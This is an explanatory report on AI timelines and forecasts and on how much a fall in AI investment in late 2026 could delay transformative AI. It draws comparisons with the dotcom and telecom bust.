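# How individuals, labs and funders would adapt if transformative AI arrives later than expected

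## What would it mean for transformative AI to arrive later than expected?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes civilisation on a large scale, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The term is defined by an effect on the world, unlike the better-known artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as skilled people do it. An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the year in which transformative AI arrives, with some chance for 2027, some for 2028, and so on. People often give only the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. Many forecasts rest on the growth of compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models.

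Whether transformative AI counts as late depends on whose plan it is measured against. A delay hurts plans that need transformative AI in order to succeed and helps those that must produce results before it arrives. Suppose a company has signed contracts to pay for data centres every quarter and counts on revenue from far more capable models in 2028. If those models come in 2030, the company must make eight more quarterly payments than planned before the revenue arrives, and it may fail first. A student two years into a doctorate loses little from the same delay and may gain, because the thesis has more time to be useful. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, chooses its threshold for transformative AI with this in mind. The threshold is the point at which AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), has made half of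 all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled global technological progress. *Broad Timelines* argues that most plans should produce results before then, because the upheaval would disrupt whatever matures afterwards.

### Current forecasts

The earliest dates from an established forecasting group come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group published its newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute gets a much later date from its panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. Ord's median and the dates on the public forecasting site Metaculus fall between those two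 groups' dates. AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers and got one date between the two and another far later than either, depending on how it asked the question (Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026).

| Forecaster | When made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
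| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, list of AGI questions | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI"; "first general AI system" | August 2028; October 2032 |
| Ord | 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
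| AI Impacts survey (Portfolio) | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 50% chance by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel (Lee) | April–May 2026 | AI beats top-10% professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 |

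An 80% interval runs from the year by which arrival has a 10% chance to the year by which it has a 90% chance, so Ord gives a 20% chance that the date falls outside his range of almost a century. According to the institute's own June 2026 summary, its 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives before 2100.

Much of the spread comes from differences between the questions. The two AI Impacts dates are 56 years apart even though they come from the same survey. AI Impacts attributes some of the gap to definition and wording but does not know why it is so large. The AI Futures milestones concern what a system can do inside an AI company, and a system could reach them well before the changes Ord has in mind. Some forecasts cannot be scored because they do not define what they predict. Lee gives the example of "AGI 2027", the last prediction for the coming twelve months in the *State of AI Report 2026*,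 an annual survey of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich.

The rest is real disagreement, and recent experience counts somewhat against the later dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most and AI experts less, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short test of a forecast about 2050, though. The AI Impacts survey also has weaknesses. Its response rate was 10%, its answers were more than 18 months old when they came out, and it probably included too few researchers from the leading companies. The earliest dates also have critics, including some who share the AI Futures group's alarm. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) puts the chance of the automated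 researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in that year as the baseline.

Even a single forecaster's uncertainty can span most of this range. Before November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, one of the best-known believers in early arrival, had a distribution for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" that peaked in 2028. Because the distribution had a long right tail, he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by that peak. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Ord remarks that a listener who heard only "four years" would take him to mean three to five.

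### How the dates moved in 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland have published revisions to their forecasts, and their dates moved later during 2025. Around the time of *AI 2027*, Lifland expected a "superhuman coder" in 2030. By the turn of the year, he expected a slightly weaker milestone, the Automated Coder, in early 2032, and Kokotajlo expected it in late 2029. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

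In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved the median forecasts for the Automated Coder earlier again, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. New models had persuaded them that AI "time horizons" were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than every 5.5 months as they had thought. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon as the length of coding task, in human working time, that the model can complete. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *q1 2026 timelines update*, noted that the new dates fell between the pair's first forecasts and those of late 2025. Another forecaster in that discussion conceded that his own views were not very stable on reflection. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines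 Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier still.

The November revision was the largest. Its main source was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an eleven-week investigation inside the company. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues estimated from this that AI had sped up progress 1.7 times. Under their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of the automated researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Both now expect it in 2027, though the medians from their extrapolations range from February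 2027 to the middle of 2028.

The November evidence is a better basis for changing course than a benchmark trend, since METR had access to staff, data and unreleased models. But outsiders will find it hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence can be interpreted in several ways. Mowshowitz thinks that people who made large revisions in November had mostly failed to believe what the companies were already telling them.

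In April Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder by about a year and a half, which is small compared with the 80% interval on his broader forecast. That interval was more than twenty years wide and already included 2027. Someone planning around the whole interval would have changed little in April and shifted some effort in November. Someone planning around the median alone would have lengthened their plan in 2025 and shortened it three times in 2026, using additional resources for each change of direction.

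### How a date can slip without bad news

A timeline also lengthens when expected years go by and nothing happens. Ord divides Kokotajlo's earlier distribution by US presidential term. It gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% during the next, 13% during the third, and 24% later than that. (Ord treats Kokotajlo's expert-level AI as transformative for this purpose, and the figures predate the November update.)

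Suppose January 2029 comes without transformative AI. The first 28% drops out. The other three figures add up to 72%, so dividing each of them by 0.72 brings the total back to 100%:

- January 2029 to January 2033: 35 ÷ 0.72, or about 49%
- January 2033 to January 2037: 13 ÷ 0.72, or about 18%
- later: 24 ÷ 0.72, or about 33%

If transformative AI had not arrived by 2029, Kokotajlo's distribution would put the chance of arrival by January 2033 at just under half, so his median would fall just after that month. His median in 2026 was 2030, so he would have moved it by about three years without learning anything discouraging about the technology, only that the early part of his distribution was wrong. The median would still be about four years away, as it was in 2026.

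The same calculation that moves the median later also raises the chance of arrival in the 2029–2033 term from 35% to 49%, so the later median is not a reason to relax.

People who put more weight on the near future would have to revise their forecasts more. Someone who gives an even chance of arrival before 2028, which lies inside the AI Futures group's November range, would have to double the probability they had given to each later year if transformative AI had not arrived by 1 January 2028. All of this assumes that people learn nothing in the meantime except that it has not arrived. In practice, they would also learn something about why it was taking longer.

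### Four causes of delay

A technical stall means that models stop improving, or improve much more slowly, even though money and compute keep flowing. Detecting one requires tracking the best models companies have, including those the public can't use. thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, judging only by Anthropic's released models, one could argue that the pace of progress has not changed apart from one jump, but that the unreleased models contradict this. If public models stop improving, it may therefore mean only that companies are holding back better ones. If the stall is real, methods that nobody has yet made to work become more valuable, and so does the research that might produce them.

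Evidence from late 2026 is mixed on whether transformative AI will arrive later than expected, partly because people have measured different things at different companies. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase, and METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks ahead, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the bottleneck finding. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* looks at real work inside OpenAI and Google and finds AI coping with much shorter tasks than forecasts assume. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027*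 or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. METR examined only Anthropic, while Naam makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company has not published the same detail. Both findings could be correct. Naam shows a gap between benchmarks and messy work, which would delay large effects on the world even if benchmark scores kept climbing.

An investment contraction is a sustained fall in the money invested in AI companies and infrastructure, or a sharp drop in its growth. The first reliable signs are cancelled data centres, smaller chip orders and slower growth of compute. Share prices are a poor guide to capability. The market fell steeply in November 2026, but thezvi's *AI #196* reports that AI systems were producing one mathematical proof after another in the same weeks. In a contraction, organisations mainly need enough cash to last until investors return, because the technology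 will then be about as capable as it was before, or more so.

Deliberate slowing happens when companies or governments hold development back, as some companies did for short periods in 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Amodei has since published a second essay on what legislation should contain. Thezvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has proposed measuring the pace by having companies publish the perplexity of their base models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Outsiders could recognise this kind of delay by an announced limit and by compute that companies own but do not use to train larger models. People who work on safety would have extra time for a known purpose, but would have to plan for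 a government or a board ending the slowdown at short notice.

Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible, without estimating how likely a slowdown is. Its members want an industry-wide pause. If they got one and 2027 passed without transformative AI, their forecast would not have failed, and a donor or company that had read it as an unconditional prediction would have misunderstood it.

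The remaining cause is slow adoption. Capable systems exist, but firms take years to reorganise around them, or laws and customers delay their use. In this case, capability measures keep rising while revenue and output lag. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading AI company's annualised revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and currently rises by about 15 points a year. If the index kept that pace for several years but revenue grew much more slowly than this ratio implies, slow adoption would be the natural explanation, although price cuts and competition could produce the same pattern.

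Ord's definition combines the power to take over with the effect on science and technology, but if adoption is slow, AI could have the first before the second. An AI system can be dangerous before it has spread through the economy. Slow adoption would be a real delay for a company with debts to pay or an office worker afraid of losing a job, because their prospects depend on how widely firms use AI. It would give a researcher trying to make AI systems safe much less extra time, perhaps none.

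These causes can also overlap. A company that loses its funding trains smaller models, which outsiders may mistake for a technical stall, and a company that fears regulation may describe a shortage of money as prudence. The order of events helps to tell the causes apart. In a funding contraction, compute growth slows before capability growth does. In a technical stall, models disappoint while data centres are still being built, and funding falls later.

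## How much delay would a fall in AI investment cause?

A fall in investment would delay transformative AI mainly by slowing the growth of compute. Companies that earn less from AI than they expected, or that must pay more to borrow, cut their capital expenditure, which goes mostly to data centres and chips. With fewer new chips, researchers do smaller training runs and fewer experiments, so their models improve more slowly. Each step takes time, and other factors can offset part of the loss at each one. On the rough arithmetic below, three years of much slower compute growth would delay the field by one to two years. In early December 2026, investors were far more cautious than they had been in the summer, but the largest companies still planned to spend more in 2027 than in 2026.

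### Share prices and credit up to early December 2026

AI shares began to fall soon after 6 October, when the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, reached a record (CNA, *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74*, 2026). At the end of that month, investors learned how much cash the data centres were consuming. Singh, in *Is the AI investment boom losing steam?*, reported that Alphabet's shares lost 13% in a day after it announced weak search revenue and a second quarter of negative free cash flow (the cash left after capital expenditure). On 3 November, US voters backed limits on data centres. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, linked that vote to heavy falls two days later in the shares of companies that supply their chips and networking gear. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in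 months*, put the drop in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at 4.4%.

The Nasdaq had its weakest November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Stocks start December higher as dollar eases, Fed and AI in focus*. The Nasdaq-100 closed the month at 27,065, nearly 14% below its October peak of 31,361 but still about 7% up on the year, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). Companies closer to the building boom fell much further. *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026) reports that on 1 December Oracle was 70% below its peak, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index of chipmakers 45% below and Nvidia nearly 40% below. On 4 December the Nasdaq-100 fell another 2.6% and Oracle another 9.4%, according to NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data*.

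These share-price falls are weak evidence about AI capability. Some followed the resignation and quick return of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and rising interest rates hurt most shares. The closest link to the technology is at OpenAI, whose annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion for two months, largely because its GPT-6.2 model had a lacklustre debut, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). In The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*, the market analyst Kyle Rodda attributes the whole autumn sell-off to fear that weak AI revenue would lead companies to invest less. On his account, investors sold because they expected cuts in investment that nobody had yet seen.

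Borrowing had slowed before shares fell. New AI debt peaked at $113 billion in June and dropped every month to $23 billion in September, according to Morgan Stanley figures in 聯合新聞網's *全球科技業AI相關舉債金額 9月劇減*. Large technology groups raised about $306 billion between January and August in the US market for investment-grade bonds, which financially strong companies issue, but raised nothing there in September.

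Morgan Stanley called this a pause. According to 高, in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车*, the bank gave three reasons: companies had done much of the year's borrowing early, permits and politics were holding up data centres, and a jump in interest rates meant some projects might have to renegotiate their terms. It expected a partial recovery in the last quarter. Large deals returned in October, so the contraction was small, with one empty month after a record summer. In a single week, SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion from shareholders, according to Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*.

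Rising borrowing costs are more worrying, especially for "neoclouds", the smaller companies that rent out specialised AI computing. Bonds of CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, yielded almost 18% on 25 November. Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that the cost of insuring against default reached record highs for CoreWeave, Oracle, SpaceX and even Alphabet.

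### Has spending itself fallen?

AI investment had not fallen in the latest accounts. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, the four biggest "hyperscalers" (operators of very large cloud data centres), all increased their spending in the quarter to September, according to a Jefferies report summarised by NDTV Profit. The report puts their expected capital expenditure for 2027 at more than $1.04 trillion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives up to $828 billion for five companies in 2026. Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2027 is higher, at about $1.4 trillion, but it covers six companies. The accounts for the last quarter of 2026 will be the first to cover the November sell-off, so a company could have started cutting since then without outsiders knowing.

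In the September quarter, free cash flow was about -$35 billion at Amazon and -$9 billion at Alphabet. It was also negative at Meta, but positive at Microsoft, at $18.6 billion. The deficits are largely a result of high spending, so they are not evidence that the companies are cutting investment. But three of the four now need savings or outside money to keep spending at this pace, whereas their other businesses used to pay for everything.

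Demand looks strong. In the quarter, Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion. In Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026), the analyst Nicholas Mersch argues that customers are using the capacity companies build, and the review concludes that the market's doubts were more about the cost of expansion than about demand. Cloud revenue overstates demand, though, because AI companies are large cloud customers and pay partly with investors' money. OpenAI alone has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. If investors stopped funding such customers, cloud revenue would fall too, weakening the strongest argument for continued spending just when companies needed it.

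Hyperscalers have so far accepted higher interest rates. For a decade up to 2025, companies sold fewer high-grade bonds when borrowing became more expensive. *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise* (Vossos, October) showed that yields and bond sales rose together in 2026. The hedge fund Sona estimated that if borrowing costs rose by another 0.25 to 0.75 percentage points, hyperscalers would mostly respond by borrowing for shorter periods. A strong company that expects huge profits, or fears that a rival will get the compute instead, has little reason to stop borrowing because rates rise by half a percentage point.

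CoreWeave has less choice. It has said it will not sell ordinary bonds at current prices and will borrow against its customers' contracts instead. On 30 November its banks began selling a loan backed by its contract with Meta. It can probably keep building as long as its customers are creditworthy, but a neocloud without such customers may have to stop.

The longer-term danger is that revenue never covers the spending. Gartner (2026), a research company, calculated in October that data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return. At most $3.6 trillion is likely to reach them, according to UA.News' *Gartner forecasts $4.9 trillion gap in AI investment returns by 2030*. Most of the gap would remain without the required return, because Gartner puts capital expenditure alone at $7.5 trillion for 2025–2030,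 about twice the expected revenue. The cut-off date matters more than the required return, because equipment bought in 2029 will keep earning after 2030, but Gartner does not expect owners to reach the required level before the end of 2032 either.

About $6 trillion of that spending falls in 2027–2030, as Dhruvaraj (2026), in *More than $3.5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending at risk by 2030*, reports, so there is time to cancel some of it. Gartner does not expect companies to do so soon. On 13 November, after the first post-election falls, Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on AI infrastructure would grow 53% in 2027, to $2.4 trillion. (That total covers more than the capital spending in its October estimate.)

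### From spending to compute

A cut in spending does not cut compute by the same proportion, because companies keep the chips they already have. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and planned to buy another 100,000 this year. If it halves the order, it will end the year with 150,000, and its compute will have grown by half instead of doubling. Its compute would shrink only if it stopped buying chips altogether and its old ones wore out.

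Companies also pay for data centres before they can use them, so sites financed in 2025 and 2026 will keep opening after new orders fall. Contracts make many later payments hard to avoid. Singh reports that Meta's future spending commitments have reached $825 billion and Alphabet's more than $1 trillion. Such commitments would keep compute growing for a while in a downturn, but they would also make the downturn more painful, since the companies would have to find the money elsewhere.

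Bankruptcy does not necessarily destroy computing capacity either. Gartner estimates that owners might have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of 2030, and expects more than 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by then. A write-down is an accounting loss, so the chips still work, and a buyer who gets them cheaply can charge less for computing than the first owner could. Lower prices would help AI researchers who still had funding, but would not pay for the next generation of chips.

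Companies can also change what they use their chips for. If revenue disappoints because fewer customers are using AI models, some of the chips that served customers become available for research. Within research, a company can protect its largest training run by doing fewer experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in one calculation that training takes only a tenth of research compute, so a company that cut its experiments by a third could at least triple the size of its main training run. The next flagship model would then show no sign of a shortage, but a year or two later the company would have fewer new methods to put into its models.

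Physical and political limits can slow the growth of compute even when money is plentiful. Trouble getting power and permits can also cause financing problems, as well as result from them. Oracle struggled to get electricity for a planned data centre in New Mexico and issued a notice of force majeure, a claim that events outside its control prevent it from meeting a contract. That put further strain on an $18 billion loan, according to 聯合新聞網.

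### From compute to capability

Algorithmic progress means companies need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. If it continued at full speed during a slump, it would make up for much of the lost compute. Whitfill and colleagues argue that algorithmic progress would slow too, because researchers need compute to find and test new algorithms.

Their model has two parts. An AI system's time horizon depends on *effective* compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency, A, in turn grows according to how much compute goes into experiments, E:

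growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

Both λ and β are positive. A higher λ means that extra experiments are more productive, and a higher β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly as the easy ones run out. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, efficiency growth settles within months at λ/β times that rate. So if companies keep splitting their compute between training and experiments in the same way, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

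The paper tested one implication of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If the model is right, each 1% increase in compute should raise time horizon by a constant percentage. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after a correction for models with an inefficient balance of size and training data. That is a good fit, but it comes from only two families, most of the time horizons were estimated indirectly from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

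One forecast is based on OpenAI's own projection of its computing costs, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The forecast assumes that growth then stays at its 2029–2030 rate and that chips keep getting cheaper at the 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after growth has slowed.

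If returns to compute diminish, as the levelling-off suggests they might, the delays would be much longer. For example, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would arrive seven years late instead of two.

The estimate that a slowdown in one company's growth would cause a few years' delay depends heavily on the assumption that compute is the only bottleneck in algorithmic research. Adding human researchers to the model changes little as long as their number grows slowly. In that version, halving compute growth cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could change the result more, because companies could increase their number much faster than they can hire people. The model explicitly excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves algorithms so fast that progress accelerates without more compute.

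METR's guess that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence against that assumption. It does not refute the model, because AIs that do research also need compute, and a company short of chips could run fewer of them. The model's starting assumption that time horizons double every seven months is more clearly out of date, since the AI Futures Project now uses 4 to 4.5 months. On the faster trend, AI would reach a one-month time horizon before OpenAI's projected slowdown had much effect, so the delay to that milestone would be shorter than four years.

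### An illustration of the delay

As an illustration with round numbers, suppose that training compute normally grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. The compute figure is at the top of the range of 4 to 5 times a year that Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024. The efficiency figure is close to the 3.5 times a year that Whitfill and colleagues calculate, though their 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37 times.

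Now suppose that for three years compute only doubles each year, instead of growing fivefold, while efficiency still triples. Each year the field falls behind its old path by another factor of 2.5, so after three years it has about one-sixteenth of the effective compute it would have had. That puts it about one year behind, because effective compute normally grows 15-fold in a year.

The table gives the same calculation for other three-year slumps. In the last two rows, efficiency growth depends on compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

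| What happens for three years | Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute below the old path | Delay at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute slows | 2x | 3x | 16 times | 1.0 year |
| Compute and efficiency both slow | 2x | 2x | 53 times | 1.5 years |
| Compute stops growing, efficiency does not slow | 1x | 3x | 125 times | 1.8 years |
| Compute slows and efficiency slows in proportion | 2x | 1.6x | 102 times | 1.7 years |
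| Compute and efficiency both stop growing | 1x | 1x | 3,375 times | 3.0 years |

The delay in the last row equals the length of the slump. It could be longer only if companies scrapped chips faster than they replaced them or researchers forgot what they knew. If algorithms keep improving at the usual pace, even a complete three-year halt in compute growth causes a delay of less than two years. The delay therefore depends more on how much algorithmic progress relies on new compute than on the exact depth of the slump.

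The delay remains after growth recovers. Once effective compute is again growing 15-fold a year, the field advances as fast as it would have without the slump, but from a lower level. In the first example, it reaches every later level about a year late.

To catch up, companies would have to increase their compute faster than normal. If it grew tenfold a year instead of fivefold, they would close the 16-fold gap in four years. They would have to buy all the compute they had put off buying, although at lower prices if chips had become cheaper in the meantime. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, lost efficiency would come back soon after the compute did, because efficiency depends on how much experimental compute the field has now and hardly at all on how it got there. In practice, research teams that have broken up take longer than that to rebuild.

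The delay from a slump also builds up gradually. After one year in which compute doubles and efficiency triples, the field is only four months behind. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will automate AI research in 2027, a contraction that begins that winter would come too late to change the date by much, especially as most of the compute for 2027 already exists or is under construction. For someone with Toby Ord's median of 2038, the whole slump could happen before transformative AI arrives and cause the full delay of one or two years, but that is small compared with the width of Ord's 80% interval. Only a much longer slump would greatly change such a person's plans. Ten years without any growth in compute would delay arrival by about six years if efficiency kept tripling each year, and by ten if efficiency stopped improving too.

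### Possible courses of a contraction

In the mildest forecasts, a correction makes the boom last longer. The market strategist Ed Yardeni, whom Ma quotes, thinks scarcer capital will make companies choose projects more carefully and lower the risk of building too much. He expects hyperscalers to keep their access to finance while weaker companies pull back. Oxford Economics suggests that a slowdown might correct itself, because lower demand for chips and other equipment would ease inflation and long-term interest rates, making borrowing cheaper again. On this view, a contraction might delay the field by a few months.

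Christopher Wood, a strategist at Jefferies, thinks the investment cycle may end much sooner than the plans for 2027 imply. According to his report, AI-driven capital expenditure accounted for 1.39 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in US output over the four quarters to September 2026. This dependence makes a gradual slowdown less plausible. If companies cut that spending sharply, the economy would weaken, their other businesses would earn less, and they would have less to spend on AI. Mark Malek of Siebert Financial warns in Khaleej Times' *Massive AI borrowing binge rattles US markets, investors* (2026) that even a moderate slowdown in construction, or revenue growth below expectations, could cause a shock in financial markets.

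A fall in AI investment could itself begin with slower AI progress, and would then slow progress further. In late September the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned of a sharper market correction, particularly if concerns about the pace of AI development or adoption lowered earnings expectations. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank is worried about how losses would spread, because AI companies' commitments to and stakes in one another make their debts harder to judge. A customer's failure could hurt its supplier, lender and shareholder, which might all be the same company. Both warnings are about financial stability, and neither includes an estimate of how much later transformative AI would arrive.

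The mild and severe forecasts differ mainly in what happens to the hyperscalers. If only neoclouds and a few AI companies lose access to credit, the hyperscalers can take over their customers and perhaps their data centres, and compute keeps growing, but more slowly. In that case, the first row of the table is a fair guide. If the hyperscalers themselves lose access to cheap money, or their shareholders force them to stop investing, compute could almost stop growing. In early December 2026 the evidence favoured the milder case, because Microsoft still generated cash and the others could still borrow. The clearest evidence against it was the record cost of insuring Alphabet's debt.

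Compute growth could also slow without a crash. Ma reports a projection in which five large companies spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and then $1 trillion every year from 2027 to 2030. Spending would be at a record but would stop growing after 2027, so the companies would add compute only through constant yearly purchases and improvements in chips. The delay from a slump stops growing once spending recovers, but the delay from a plateau would grow for as long as the plateau lasted. If compute only doubled each year from then on, while efficiency still tripled, the field would fall another four months behind its old path every year and would be three years behind after nine years.

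## What happened after earlier technology investment booms collapsed?

After the dotcom bust began in March 2000, the Nasdaq took 15 years to regain its peak. US business investment in information technology (IT) regained its peak in about three years, and internet use kept growing throughout. Many companies went bankrupt while the technology they had paid for was spreading. AI could follow the same course, but its hardware loses value much faster than fibre-optic cable or railway track, so a long pause in AI investment would leave less usable equipment behind.

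### The dotcom and telecom bust

The dotcom and telecom booms both ended in 2000. Investors had bid up the shares of dotcoms, which were new companies that did business over the internet. Telecom companies had spent heavily on cables to carry the traffic, and most of the physical investment was in telecoms. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies technology bubbles, points out that the dotcoms had giant valuations but built little apart from some warehouses.

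*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the telecom boom to 1997, after new technology and regulation had made the industry's future very hard to forecast. Capital spending by listed telecom companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. Internet traffic was doubling each year, as Odlyzko noticed at the time, but almost everyone believed it was growing about tenfold. Over three years, tenfold growth multiplies traffic by 1,000 and doubling multiplies it by eight, so a network built for the forecast would have had 125 times the capacity it needed.

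The Nasdaq peaked on 10 March 2000. By October 2002 it had fallen 77%, and nearly 5,000 companies had failed, according to The Hustle's *What happens when the AI bubble pops?*. Amazon had sold €690 million of convertible bonds (debt that lenders can exchange for shares) the month before the peak. It lost $1.4 billion in 2000 but ended the year with $1.1 billion in cash and securities. That money helped it survive, as did growing sales and staff cuts in early 2001, and it made its first quarterly profit at the end of 2001. The online grocer Webvan ran out of money in July 2001, although ordering groceries online later became common.

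The losses spread to suppliers. Cisco, which made much of the internet's networking equipment, had bought parts for orders that never came and wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory in the spring of 2001. It survived because it had ample cash and a profitable core business, but its shares did not regain their 2000 peak until December 2025.

Many telecom companies had borrowed to build, and they still had to pay interest when the expected traffic failed to arrive. Global Crossing, which owned an international fibre network, went bankrupt in January 2002, and a Singaporean company took control of it for $250 million. Caslon, an Australian consultancy, cites an OECD estimate that US companies sold more than $30 billion of international telecom infrastructure to foreign buyers for $4 billion between 2000 and 2004. Deutsche Telekom and France Telecom also had very large debts, but survived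 by refinancing them (sometimes with government guarantees), selling new shares and non-essential assets, and cutting investment sharply.

In 2002 only 2.7% of fibre-optic lines were in use. If traffic had doubled every year and nobody had laid more cable, filling the rest would have taken just over five years. It took longer because better equipment let each fibre carry more. The cable was still usable when demand arrived, and the new owners had paid so little for it that they could profit at prices that would have ruined the companies that built it.

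### Share prices, investment and use

The Nasdaq did not close above its 2000 peak until April 2015. Broader share indices recovered sooner. The S&P 500 regained its 2000 high about five years after its 2002 low, but fell again in the financial crisis and did not fully recover until 2013. These dates reflect both how overpriced shares were in 2000 and how badly companies did afterwards.

Investment recovered much faster. Mark Doms, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, gives yearly growth rates in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (2004). The table converts them into levels, with investment at the end of 2000 set to 100.

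| US business investment, end of year | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All IT, in dollars | 100 | 83 | 84 | 97 |
| Communications equipment, in dollars | 100 | 79 | 71 | 82 |
| Computers, in dollars | 100 | 77 | 83 | 104 |
| All IT, adjusted for prices | 100 | 89 | 93 | 112 |
| Computers, adjusted for prices | 100 | 97 | 119 | 166 |

Companies spent 23% less on computers in 2001, but prices fell 21%, so the quantity they bought, adjusted for quality, fell by only 3.5%. Two years later they were buying two-thirds more than before the bust. If AI chips kept getting cheaper for the same performance, a cut in AI budgets would likewise reduce the amount of compute purchased by a smaller percentage than spending. Spending on communications equipment, where the overbuilding was worst, was still 18% below its 2000 level after three years.

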